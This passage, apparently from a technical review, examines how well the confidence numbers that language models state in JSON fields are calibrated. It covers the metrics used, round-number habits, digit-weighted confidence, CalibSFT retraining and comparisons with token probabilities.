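In both formulas, $H$ is the share of right answers with confidence above a cutoff, and $F$ is the share of wrong answers with confidence above it. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong answers have confidence above the cutoff, then $\Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$ is 0.842 − (−0.524) = 1.366.

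As written, meta-$d'$ and $d'$ both measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and neither measures performance on the task. They differ only in the cutoff. For meta-$d'$ it is 0.9 or 0.95, after rescaling the numbers to run from 0 to 1, and for $d'$ it is supposedly the model's own criterion. Their ratio therefore compares the separation at two cutoffs, and can't show how much of the information available to the model is reflected in its stated confidence.

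The results for LLaMA-4-Scout illustrate the problem. Its ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ rose from 0.76 on the 0–100 scale to 0.83 on the 0–20 scale, but its meta-$d'$ rose only from 1.52 to 1.55. Most of the increase in the ratio comes from a smaller $d'$. Dividing meta-$d'$ by the ratio gives a $d'$ of 2.00 on the 0–100 scale and 1.87 on the 0–20 scale, although accuracy was 72.0% and 72.6%, respectively.

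Meta-$d'$ on its own is a reasonable measure of separation, and it was 0.03 to 0.12 higher on the 0–20 scale for all seven models. But the same cutoff divides each scale differently. Confidence above 0.9 means 91 to 100 on the 0–100 scale, 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale, and only 5 on the 0–5 scale. Some of the advantage could come from where the cutoff falls among the values a model reports most often. AUROC avoids this problem because it needs no cutoff, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale.

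ECE is also lower on the 0–20 scale, but most of that advantage may depend on the choice of bins. On MMLU, with ten bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 on the 0–100 scale and 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With bins that each held the same number of answers, the values were 0.051 and 0.048. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the same change of bins reduced the difference between the scales from 0.033 to 0.003.

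Merdjanovska and colleagues also tried a shorter scale, from 0 to 9, and found it almost equally as useful as the 0–100 scale. They measured usefulness as the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a program rejects more and more of the least confident ones. Qwen3-32B scored 0.716 on the 0–9 scale and 0.713 on the 0–100 scale, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.773 and 0.771. On the shorter scale, the five most common values covered 99% of both models' numbers, as expected with only ten values available.

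A developer can easily try a 0–20 scale by asking for a whole number and dividing it by 20:

```json
{"answer": "Danube", "confidence": 19}
```

The evidence is too weak to assume that this will work better, so it needs a test on the developer's own labelled examples.

### Starting the scale above zero

Dai and Wang also tested scales that ended at 100 but started at 20, 40 or 60, with the lowest number still meaning no confidence. Starting at 20 made no significant difference. On the 60–100 scale, a model should express 90% confidence as 96, which is 90% of the way from 60 to 100.

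Both models' confidence numbers spanned a narrower range on the 60–100 scale than proportional conversion from the 0–100 scale would give. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's numbers spanned about 12 points on the 0–100 scale and about 3 on the 60–100 scale, where proportional conversion would have given about 5. Qwen3-30B's span fell from about 8 points to little more than 1.

The efficiency ratio fell for all six models, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. The fixed cutoff may explain part of the drop, because a reply of 95 on the 60–100 scale converts to 0.875 and no longer counts as high confidence. The narrower span doesn't depend on any cutoff, and it is reason enough not to start a confidence field at 60 in the hope of getting finer distinctions among high values.

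### Number habits, easy questions and human rounding

Unusual scales can help distinguish a habit of writing round numbers from a real estimate. On a scale from 0 to 73, the equivalents of 90%, 95% and 100% are 66, 69 and 73, none of which is a multiple of five. A model that converted its estimates to this scale should therefore write far fewer multiples of five. Dai and Wang tried this scale and four others like it.

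| Scale | Multiples of five among the available numbers | Among GPT-5.2's numbers | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 21 of 101 (21%) | 94.2% | 88.7–96.5% |
| 0–97 | 20 of 98 (20%) | 89.1% | 85.3–93.8% |
| 0–73 | 15 of 74 (20%) | 76.8% | 71.2–82.6% |
| 14–86 | 15 of 73 (21%) | 72.1% | 68.5–80.1% |
| 7–79 | 14 of 73 (19%) | 74.5% | 69.8–81.2% |
| 3–38 | 7 of 36 (19%) | 58.3% | 58.3–68.4% |

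Multiples of five remained far more common than their share of the scale. The 0–97 scale gives a particularly clear example. Gemini had written 100 in 68.4% of its replies on the 0–100 scale, so it should often have written 97 here. Instead, 93.8% of its numbers were multiples of five. (The count may have left out replies of 100, which exceed the limit by too little to register as violations.)

On the 3–38 scale, 8.6% of GPT-5.2's numbers and 21.2% of Qwen3-30B's were clearly outside the permitted range. Enforcing a `minimum` and `maximum` would prevent such replies, but would not make the model convert its estimate to the scale correctly.

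These results are good evidence that habit influences the confidence a model states. Dai and Wang also examined the token probabilities of two models on MMLU. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five received 92.4% of the probability in LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94.1% in Qwen3-235B. On the 0–20 scale, they received 67.3% and 69.8%.

They attribute the drop to the shorter scale having fewer familiar round numbers, but multiples of five make up 24% of that scale (5 of 21 numbers), compared with 21% of the longer one. A simpler explanation is that 90 and 95 correspond to 18 and 19 on the 0–20 scale, which aren't multiples of five, so the share would fall even if a model kept using the same few levels of confidence. Multiples of five still appeared almost three times as often on the shorter scale as they would if answers were spread evenly, compared with more than four times as often on the longer one.

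The probabilities are weak evidence about the cause. At temperature 0, a model writes the most likely token, so the token for 95 will have a high probability whether the number comes from habit or from a careful estimate. Qwen also writes numbers digit by digit, so 95 takes two tokens, and Dai and Wang don't explain how they dealt with this.

Easy questions could explain why the numbers are high. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), which expressed confidence in words instead of numbers, a model labelled 99.89% of 47,391 extracted water-temperature ranges as "high" confidence. Temperature ranges are easy to recognise in a text, so the high confidence may be justified, although nobody had yet checked the labels' accuracy.

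Models still state high confidence when questions get harder. Gemini's accuracy was 82% on MMLU, 75% on GSM8K and 70% on TruthfulQA, yet it gave a confidence of 100 in 66.1%, 69.2% and 69.8% of its replies, respectively. The other five models also gave their most common number slightly more often on the two harder datasets than on MMLU. Yang and colleagues likewise found that confidence stayed high across ten datasets as average accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.5.

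The earnings calls are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. If models were more confident on calls that were easy to rate, they should also have agreed more on those calls. But when Boustanifar and Mansouri kept only the calls on which both models in a pair were at or above their usual confidence, the average correlation between the two models' scores fell from 0.52 to 0.48. Selecting those calls can also make the scores vary less, which by itself lowers the correlation. Even if the questions were easy, that would explain confidence values in the nineties but not why models so rarely write 93.

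Models may give round confidence values because they learned human rounding from their training text. People often say they are 90% or 95% sure, but rarely 93%. This explanation is hard to distinguish from a general preference for certain number tokens, because people wrote most of the text in which those numbers are common. Both explanations predict that multiples of five will remain common even on unusual scales.

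Ratings of something other than confidence could help show whether the clustering comes from a general habit with numbers or from the way people talk about being sure. Boustanifar and Mansouri also asked for a score from 0 to 1 for how clearly managers answered questions, and Mistral's model gave at least half of the transcripts the same score. That suggests a general habit with numbers, although many managers may have been about equally clear. A better test would use the same scales as confidence to ask for quantities with known, evenly spread values, such as the percentage of words in a text that are verbs. If the models' answers clustered just as strongly there, the way people talk about being sure would not be needed to explain the pattern.

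## What few distinct values cost, and what digit probabilities recover

Software that filters on a confidence field can only place its cutoff between values the model writes. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured the effect of this limit using SST-2, a set of 872 sentences from film reviews that Qwen3-32B labelled as positive or negative. In reply to a plain-text prompt, the model wrote eight different percentages (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and it gave 95 in more than half of its answers.

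If a program rejects the least confident 23.6% of these answers, the labels it keeps are 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, it has to use the next cutoff, which rejects 39.7% and leaves labels that are 98.7% accurate. No cutoff lies in between because about 140 answers share one confidence value. Judging from these percentages, moving to the next cutoff rejects about 133 right answers to remove about seven wrong ones.

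The example is an unfavorable case because the looser cutoff just misses 98%. A developer who accepts 97.9% can use that cutoff without losing anything.

### Gaps in the accuracy-rejection curve

An *accuracy-rejection curve* plots the accuracy of the answers a program keeps against the share it rejects. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, proposed it for classifiers that may decline to answer. The area under the curve (AUARC) summarizes it in one number, and higher is better.

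A field with eight values gives only eight real points on this curve. By convention the curve also ends at 100% accuracy when the program has rejected everything. The area under the curve depends on how one connects these points, and many researchers use straight lines.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and always writes 0.95. The curve then has only one real point, at 70% accuracy with nothing rejected. Drawing a straight line from there to the conventional end point, 100% accuracy with everything rejected, gives an area of 0.85, even though every answer has the same confidence value. The stepwise method holds accuracy at 70% until another cutoff is available, and since there isn't one, the area is 0.70.

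Merdjanovska and colleagues computed both areas for five kinds of confidence, averaged over four classification datasets. *Consistency sampling* is majority voting over four answers.

| Confidence from Qwen3-32B | Area, straight lines | Rank | Area, steps | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency sampling | 0.808 | 1 | 0.683 | 5 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 2 | 0.713 | 4 |
| Stated confidence for the better of two guesses | 0.757 | 3 | 0.731 | 2 |
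| Average stated confidence over four replies | 0.741 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 |

Consistency sampling fell from first place to last, and it did the same among the four methods that the researchers could test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With four answers per question, the share that agree can take only a few values. If all four agree on most questions, the line to the conventional end point makes up most of the curve.

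A field that always holds the same number tells the reader nothing about which answers are correct, yet it could have ranked first when areas were computed with straight lines. Randomly assigned confidence had an area of 0.652, roughly Qwen's accuracy on these datasets, so a constant number would score about (0.652 + 1)/2 = 0.83, more than any method in the table.

Steps can slightly understate performance in the middle of the curve, because a program can break ties at random. On SST-2, it could reject about 22 of the 140 tied answers at random and reach 98% accuracy on average, with about 26% of answers rejected in total. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) accounts for random tie-breaking in its measure by averaging over every possible order within a tied group. It also counts accepted errors as a share of all answers, which is zero when the program accepts nothing, so the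 curve needs no artificial end point.

### Averaging over the digits

When a model writes 95, it also assigns probabilities to the digits it didn't write. Digit-weighted confidence uses them. For a tokenizer that gives each digit its own token, Merdjanovska and colleagues add the average tens digit, times ten, to the average units digit:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P_{\text{tens}}(d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P_{\text{units}}(d)$$

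Suppose the field reads 95. At the tens position the model gave 9 a probability of 0.7, 8 a probability of 0.25 and 7 a probability of 0.05. At the units position it gave 5 a probability of 0.8 and 0 a probability of 0.2. The two sums are

$$0.7 \times 90 + 0.25 \times 80 + 0.05 \times 70 = 86.5$$

$$0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 4$$

so the digit-weighted confidence is 90.5. Another answer marked 95 might get 93.8 or 88.1, and a program can then place a cutoff between them.

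The calculation takes a shortcut by treating the two digits as independent. The units probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 apply only after a 9, because that is the digit the model wrote. After an 8 it might have preferred a 0. The exact average is

$$\sum_{t} P(t)\Bigl[10t + \sum_{u} u\,P(u \mid t)\Bigr],$$

where $t$ is the tens digit and $u$ the units digit. It requires running the model again with each plausible tens digit filled in, whereas an ordinary API call reports probabilities only along the text the model actually wrote.

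The shortcut causes little error here. If 0 and 5 were equally likely after both 8 and 7, the exact result would be 90.05. With any units digits, the error could not exceed 1.5 points, because the alternatives to 9 have a combined probability of 0.3 and their average units digit can differ from 4 by at most 5.

The formula has no term for the number 100, which is a bigger problem. Suppose the model writes 95, having given the first digit a probability of 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 1, with the 1 nearly always leading to 100. If the average after a 9 is 94, the true average is 0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 100 = 95.8. The formula counts the 1 as ten and gives 63 + 3 + 4 = 70. A developer whose model often writes 100 has to treat a leading 1 as a separate case or use a scale that stops at 99.

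### Other tokenizers and decimals

The calculation changes with the way the tokenizer splits the number and with the scale the schema asks for.

| Field | Tokens | Digit-weighted confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | `9` `5` | 10 × average tens digit + average units digit |
| 95 | `95` | average over the whole numbers 0 to 100 |
| 0.95 | `0` `.` `9` `5` | P(1) + P(0) × (average tenths digit/10 + average hundredths digit/100) |
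| 0.95 | `0` `.` `95` | P(1) + P(0) × average decimal part |

When each whole number from 0 to 100 is a single token, *ConfTuner* (2025) rescales the model's scores for those numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. If 95 has a probability of 0.6, 90 has 0.3 and 100 has 0.1, the weighted average is 57 + 27 + 10 = 94. This calculation is exact and needs no special case for 100.

For a decimal, the calculation must also include the digit before the point, since a 1 there means full confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that does this for numbers with one decimal place. With two places and the digit probabilities from the example above, the part after the point averages 0.905. If the model gave the leading digit a probability of 0.9 for 0 and 0.1 for 1, the result is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.905 ≈ 0.915. In JSON, the model can also close the object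 after 0.9, which counts as a hundredths digit of 0.

A tokenizer with multi-digit tokens can cause errors in the average. After the decimal point, the tokens `9` and `90` both mean 0.9, but code that reads tokens as whole numbers and divides by 100 turns `9` into 0.09. Suppose `95` has a probability of 0.6, `9` has 0.3 and `8` has 0.1. The correct average is 0.57 + 0.27 + 0.08 = 0.92, but that code gets 0.605.

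The probability of the first digit alone cannot replace the average. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) gives the example of a score of 3.8, where the probability of the 3 also depends on what may follow it.

The parsed JSON doesn't contain these averages, so the program has to keep the raw tokens with their probabilities, which only some APIs return, and find the ones that belong to the confidence field. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) did this for ratings from 1 to 5 by looking for the text "Score:" and taking the next digit, since earlier reasoning could also contain digits. In JSON, the program can look for the key name instead. When a rating was missing from the 20 most likely tokens, the researchers gave it a probability of 0.00001.

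Rescaling the digit probabilities to add up to 1 also helps. Constrained decoding leaves the ratios between permitted digits unchanged, so the rescaled probabilities should be the same whether an API reports probabilities from before or after it applies the schema.

### Many more values, about the same calibration

Merdjanovska and colleagues applied their formula to the same four datasets. It needs no extra call to the model.

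| Qwen3-32B, four datasets | Number as written | Digit-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct values per dataset | 8 to 12 | 630 to 2,227 |
| Share of the five commonest values | 92% | 1% |
| Area under the curve, steps | 0.713 | 0.736 |
| AUROC | 0.661 | 0.670 |
| ECE | 0.235 | 0.234 |

Resolution improved greatly, but calibration did not improve. The ranking of right answers above wrong ones improved only slightly. AUROC is the fairer measure of ranking here because it gives tied answers half credit, whereas part of the gain in area comes from having more cutoffs.

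On SST-2, digit-weighted confidence reached 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%, so a program with that accuracy target could keep more of them. But breaking the tie at random would have required rejecting only about 26%, so the result isn't evidence that the digit probabilities picked out the wrong answers among the tied ones.

Averaging four sampled replies did about as well as digit weighting, with an area of 0.734 and an AUROC of 0.678. It used 6.8 times as many tokens as asking for the label alone, compared with 1.7 times for digit weighting. Sampling can still give finer values when an API doesn't return token probabilities.

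A short calculation from Fan and colleagues explains why averaging can't do much about overconfidence. Suppose a model samples its number $s$ from a distribution with average $\bar s$ and variance $v$. For any target $t$, the expected squared error is

$$E[(s-t)^2] = (\bar s - t)^2 + v.$$

Replacing the sampled number with its average removes only the variance $v$. If the model writes 0.95 three times out of four and 0.75 otherwise, the average is 0.90 and the variance is 0.0075. If the answer has only a 60% chance of being right, overconfidence adds (0.90 − 0.60)² = 0.09 to the expected squared error, twelve times as much as the variance, and averaging does not reduce it.

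Fan and colleagues also tested digit weighting on mathematics and programming. They used Qwen3-8B without further training and after three kinds of reinforcement learning: GRPO, which rewards only correct answers, and RLCR and DCPO, which also reward accurate confidence numbers. The model wrote its confidence between tags after giving its answer and analyzing what might be wrong with it.

| Subject | Training | AUROC, as written | AUROC, digit-weighted | ECE, as written | ECE, digit-weighted |
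|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | None | 0.644 | 0.765 | 0.472 | 0.442 |
| | GRPO | 0.775 | 0.864 | 0.199 | 0.192 |
| | RLCR | 0.831 | 0.852 | 0.159 | 0.163 |
| | DCPO | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.217 | 0.188 |
| Code | None | 0.690 | 0.782 | 0.418 | 0.389 |
| | GRPO | 0.753 | 0.833 | 0.182 | 0.155 |
| | RLCR | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| | DCPO | 0.776 | 0.849 | 0.153 | 0.152 |

AUROC rose in all eight cases, by up to 0.12, while ECE never changed by more than 0.03. The gains in ranking are much larger than on the classification datasets. One likely reason is that the written numbers lost more information here. The prompt gave 0.3 and 0.8 as examples, which suggests a single decimal place, and the model sampled its replies at a temperature of 0.7, whereas Merdjanovska and colleagues took the most likely token each time.

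Reasoning could reduce the benefit. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) studied models that grade other models' outputs. It found that the average over score tokens beat the single most likely score, partly because the most likely score often produced ties. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it put most of its probability on one score, and the two methods performed similarly. The models in the table also reasoned step by step, but most still gained, so a developer would have to test each model.

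*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* mainly proposes replacing digits with two reserved tokens, one for high and one for low confidence. The confidence score is the probability of the high token divided by the sum of both tokens' probabilities. Because this ratio varies smoothly with the model's parameters, training can adjust it directly instead of rewarding sampled numbers. On mathematics, this method reached an AUROC of 0.933 and an ECE of 0.094, while training a digit-weighted average in the same direct way gave only 0.671 and 0.251. These results come from single training runs, but they suggest that a method that works for reading confidence from a finished model's digits may work poorly for training the model.

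### Changing which numbers the model starts from

Digit weighting can only average over numbers to which the model assigns substantial probability. If the model puts nearly all its probability on 90 and 95, whether its answer is right or wrong, the average will always lie between them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* shows that the same concentration slows training. In three untrained models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B), fewer than 5% of replies had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers got high numbers too.

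Reinforcement learning changes the probability of a number according to how its reward compares with the average. If the model writes number $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and expected reward $u_i$, and $\bar u$ is its average reward, the push on that number's score is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u).$$

If an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the reward is minus the squared error, the best confidence to report is 0.5. If the model writes 0.95 with probability 0.99 and 0.5 with probability 0.01, the expected gradient towards 0.5 is about 0.002. If both were equally likely, it would be 0.051, about 25 times as large. When the model writes 0.5 with probability 0.01, that value appears in only about 8% of groups of eight attempts.

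Results from Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR fit this account. The model's accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each reply then gets a new confidence number, which is the average of the question's success rate and the reply's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For a question with 40 right answers out of 50, the right replies get 0.90 and the wrong ones get 0.40.

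Of these targets, 61% are exactly 0 or 1, because the model solves many questions every time or never. The researchers therefore drew 349 replies for each of 100 target values. The model learns the confidence number from all the replies, but learns the reasoning and the answer only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't learn its own mistakes.

They tested this on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of general questions, with the confidence between tags. They also read the digit after "0." as a weighted average, using the middle of each interval:

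$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

With the probabilities 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 for 9, 8 and 7, this gives 0.915. The table shows RLCR with and without CalibSFT beforehand.

| Before RLCR | Confidence | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, general | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | As written | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| | Digit-weighted | 0.836 | 0.150 | 0.697 | 0.305 |
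| CalibSFT | As written | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |
| | Digit-weighted | 0.877 | 0.101 | 0.715 | 0.193 |

Retraining helped far more than digit weighting, which again improved AUROC a little and ECE hardly at all. After CalibSFT, digit weighting made ECE slightly worse. This version of digit weighting ignores the second decimal, which the retrained model had learned to use, and it can't produce a confidence above 0.95.

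The retrained model also used many more distinct values. On a typical mathematics set, the model trained with RLCR alone used about 16, and the three most common made up 68% of replies. With CalibSFT, it used about 87, and the top three made up 21%.

Average AUROC and ECE improved for all five reinforcement learning methods in the study, but not on every dataset. On DROP, a reading test that the model mostly got right, ECE under DCPO rose from 0.023 to 0.136 while AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.759. ECE had been low because the model wrote numbers close to its average accuracy every time. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning afterwards lowered AUROC on the general questions from 0.657 to 0.612.

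For a program with a cutoff, the most useful result is how many answers it can accept at a guaranteed error rate. The researchers used half of the questions to choose a cutoff that, with 95% certainty, keeps errors among accepted answers to at most 10%, then tested it on the other half. On mathematics, the program could accept 31.4% of answers with RLCR alone and 62.6% when CalibSFT was added. Perfect ranking would have allowed 82%. On the general questions, RLCR alone had no usable cutoff even at a 20% error limit, while adding CalibSFT let the program accept 20.3% of answers.

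## Stated confidence and token probabilities measured on the same answers

A program that reads the probabilities of the confidence digits can also read those of the answer's tokens. Each answer then has two numbers, the stated confidence and a score calculated from token probabilities, and they often disagree. Before comparing them, a developer has to make sure the token score covers only the answer, because most of the tokens in a short JSON object aren't part of it.

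### Scoring one value in a JSON object

Suppose the model writes "Danube" as two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. Their product is 0.72 and their geometric mean is 0.85. Once the model is following a format, the braces, quotation marks and key names around the answer have probabilities close to 1. If a program includes eight such tokens in the geometric mean, the score rises to $0.72^{1/10} = 0.97$. The score for a doubtful answer with token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 would rise from 0.45 to 0.85. The two scores differ by 0.40 when the program scores only the value, and by 0.12 when it includes the formatting tokens.

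The extra tokens can also change which answer ranks higher. Suppose one answer is a single token with probability 0.8, and another has four tokens whose probabilities multiply to 0.64. The geometric means of their token probabilities are 0.80 and 0.89. Adding eight structural tokens with probabilities close to 1 to each answer raises the means to 0.976 and 0.963, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

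A program can find the right tokens by locating the answer's characters in the raw text and keeping every token that overlaps them. Some tokenizers may join the opening quotation mark to the answer's first letters, and that token has to be kept. It is better to leave out a separate closing quotation mark, because its probability mostly reflects whether the model might have continued the answer, for example from "Danube" to "Danube River". The digits of the confidence field must also be left out, or the token score would partly measure the stated confidence.

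Key order also matters here, because the token score of an answer depends on the stated confidence only if the model writes the confidence field first.

Hidden reasoning causes a bigger problem for token scores. Suppose a model concludes "Danube" in seven of ten reasoning runs and "Rhine" in the other three. Each time, it copies its conclusion into the JSON with a probability near 1, so the token score is close to 1 in all ten replies, including the three wrong ones. Most of the comparisons below used models that answered without reasoning first, so they may overstate how useful token scores are for models that do reason.

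### Probabilities before and after blocking

Constrained decoding rescales the probabilities of the permitted tokens, which can make an answer look much more likely than it was. Suppose a schema permits only "positive", "negative" and "neutral", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, with most of the remaining 0.90 on "mixed". Rescaling raises the probability of "positive" to 0.60 and hides the fact that "mixed" was much more likely.

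The distortion can be worse for values that span several tokens, because the software rescales the probabilities separately at each step. For example, a schema might permit the document types "credit note" and "invoice". The model gives "credit" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "invoice" 0.3. After "credit", it gives "note" only 0.05, because it nearly always continues with "card".

| | "credit note" | "invoice" |
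|---|---|---|
| Probability without blocking | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Share between the two permitted values | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Probability with blocking at each step | 0.67 × 1 = 0.67 | 0.33 |

Once the model has written "credit", the schema allows only "note" next, so the probability of "note" becomes 1. The schema has made the less likely value the more likely one. Single-token labels, such as A and B, avoid this second problem.

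An API could report the probabilities from before or after blocking, and developers should check which. One way is to ask which river runs through Vienna with a schema that permits only one wrong answer:

```json
{"answer": {"enum": ["Rhine"]}}
```

If the API reports a probability near 1 for the start of "Rhine", it is returning probabilities from after blocking; if it reports a low one, they are from before. The probabilities from before blocking are more useful because, in the document example, they would include the 0.05 for "note". A program can calculate the rescaled probabilities from the originals if the API returns all the permitted tokens, but it can't recover the originals from the rescaled ones.

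### Two early comparisons with opposite results

Training on human feedback can damage the calibration of a model's probabilities, since it rewards preferred answers rather than probabilities that match how often each answer is right. *Just Ask for Calibration* therefore tested whether stated confidence was better calibrated in such models. Many of them did not provide token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's probability.

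The table compares this share with the confidence the models stated alongside a single guess. The area is under a curve that plots accuracy against the fraction of answers kept, so it isn't an AUROC.

| Model | Dataset | ECE, sampled | ECE, stated | Area, sampled | Area, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| | SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.820 | 0.843 |
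| | TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.462 | 0.622 |
| Claude 1 | TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| | SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.786 | 0.663 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.418 | 0.411 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE on all three datasets for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses with a probability for each reduced its ECE on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 0.056. Claude 2's stated confidence had the lower ECE on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA but not on SciQ, and Claude 1's did only on TriviaQA. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, stated confidence was better by some measures but not others.

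These results don't show that stated confidence beats the token score of a JSON value. If a model writes "Danube" six times, "the Danube" three times and "Rhine" once, the sampled share counts both wordings of the first answer and is 0.9, while the probability of the exact wording "Danube" is closer to 0.6. The two methods could also give different answers to the same question, so differences in accuracy could affect the comparison.

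Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, reached the opposite conclusion with actual token probabilities. Four models answered questions from Google searches and wrote "certain" or "uncertain" after each answer. The researchers also labeled each answer "certain" or "uncertain" based on the average log-probability of its tokens, using the cutoff that worked best on a separate fifth of the data. They then counted how often each kind of label matched whether the answer was correct.

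| Model | Stated word | Token probability | Always "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 45.1% | 72.5% | 70.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 71.9% | 70.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 51.8% | 65.5% | 59.8% |
| ChatGPT | 52.5% | 67.4% | 57.7% |

The last column, which follows from the models' accuracy, makes the result less impressive. Marking every Llama2 answer as uncertain would have been right 70.4% of the time, because the model answered only 29.6% of the questions correctly. Most of the token probabilities' advantage therefore comes from having a cutoff suited to hard questions, which the stated words didn't have. For ChatGPT, however, token probabilities did almost ten points better than giving every answer the same label. The best cutoff also varied between datasets, so a developer can't reuse one cutoff everywhere.

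### One answer, scored after different prompts

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers fixed and varied only how they measured confidence. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU, giving 20 combinations of model and dataset. The plain-text prompt asked for a short guess and the probability that the guess was correct, which the models wrote after the labels "Guess:" and "Probability:".

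The researchers kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label, and calculated the answer's token score with several different texts placed before it. For example, to get the score after a bare question, they gave the model only the question and the word "Answer:" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its earlier answer.

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Average score |
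|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 | |
| Token score after a bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 | 0.149 |
| Token score in the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 | 0.732 |

Stated confidence had a clearly higher AUROC than the token score computed with the bare question and a somewhat lower AUROC than the one computed with the original prompt. Using the original prompt instead of the bare question raised the token score's AUROC in all 20 combinations. Rescaling can't produce this improvement, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

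Most of the improvement came from telling the model to keep its guess short. With "Answer:" at the start of the model's turn, adding that instruction raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. A likely reason is that a chat model often replies to a bare question with a full sentence, so the probability of the one-word answer "Danube" depends partly on how likely the model is to answer in one word.

The two ECE values, averaged over all 20 combinations, are almost identical, but the token scores usually erred in opposite directions. The average token score was below accuracy in 18 combinations after a bare question and above accuracy in all 20 with the original prompt. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in eight of the ten combinations where the model was right more than half the time, and in none where it was right less often.

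Changing the context can change whether stated confidence or token probability looks better. Kim and Kang counted a reversal only if the 95% intervals for the difference between the two signals excluded zero in both contexts. By that rule, eight of the 20 comparisons reversed under ECE and eight under AUROC. Without it, 13 reversed under AUROC.

The pattern held in larger models, including Qwen2.5-72B, and when the models gave percentages instead of decimals. In base models, the original prompt improved AUROC in only nine of 20 combinations. The context mattered much less when the models chose a lettered option. It changed the AUROC difference by 0.043 on average and never changed which signal had the higher AUROC. The simpler prompt in that test already asked for a single letter, so the answer format was clear.

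### Why the original prompt fits a JSON field

When an API returns token probabilities with a JSON reply, they come from the same prompt as the reply. They depend on the instructions, any reasoning and the keys already written, so a developer gets the score from the right context without another call. The relevant comparison for a confidence field is therefore 0.757 against 0.702. In that context, the token score also had the lower ECE, 0.308 against 0.433.

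Kim and Kang also repeated the test with answers that the models had written when asked only for a short guess, and the results support this choice. The token score ranked those answers best when computed with the prompt that had produced them, with an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.730 for the prompt that also asked for a probability and 0.573 for a bare question. Matching the prompt to the answer seems to matter more than any particular wording.

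Token scores are also higher when an answer is scored in the context where it was written. The researchers compared each model's answers to the same question from the confidence prompt and from a shorter prompt. When both answers were scored after a bare question, their average scores differed by 0.008. When both were scored in the confidence prompt, the answers written there averaged 0.187 higher. A developer who uses one model to score values from another prompt or another model should therefore expect lower scores and set a separate cutoff.

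In the plain-text experiment, asking for a probability raised the average token score from 0.663 to 0.732 but changed the score's AUROC by only 0.002. If adding a confidence key to JSON has the same effect, a program with a fixed cutoff on the token score would accept more answers, though their ranking would hardly change.

### When wording matters more than correctness

Kim and Kang also inserted answers they had chosen into the model's reply and had the model write only the probability. On average, the model gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one. It gave both answers the same number in 46% of the pairs and gave the wrong answer the higher number in 22%.

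Wording had a larger effect. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and supplying the dataset's main form instead of the first alias raised stated confidence by 0.114 on average. When the researchers used the alias as the correct answer, the plausible wrong answer got slightly more confidence than the right one. Rewriting a JSON value, for example from "USA" to "United States of America", before asking a model to rate it could therefore change the stated confidence more than an actual error would.

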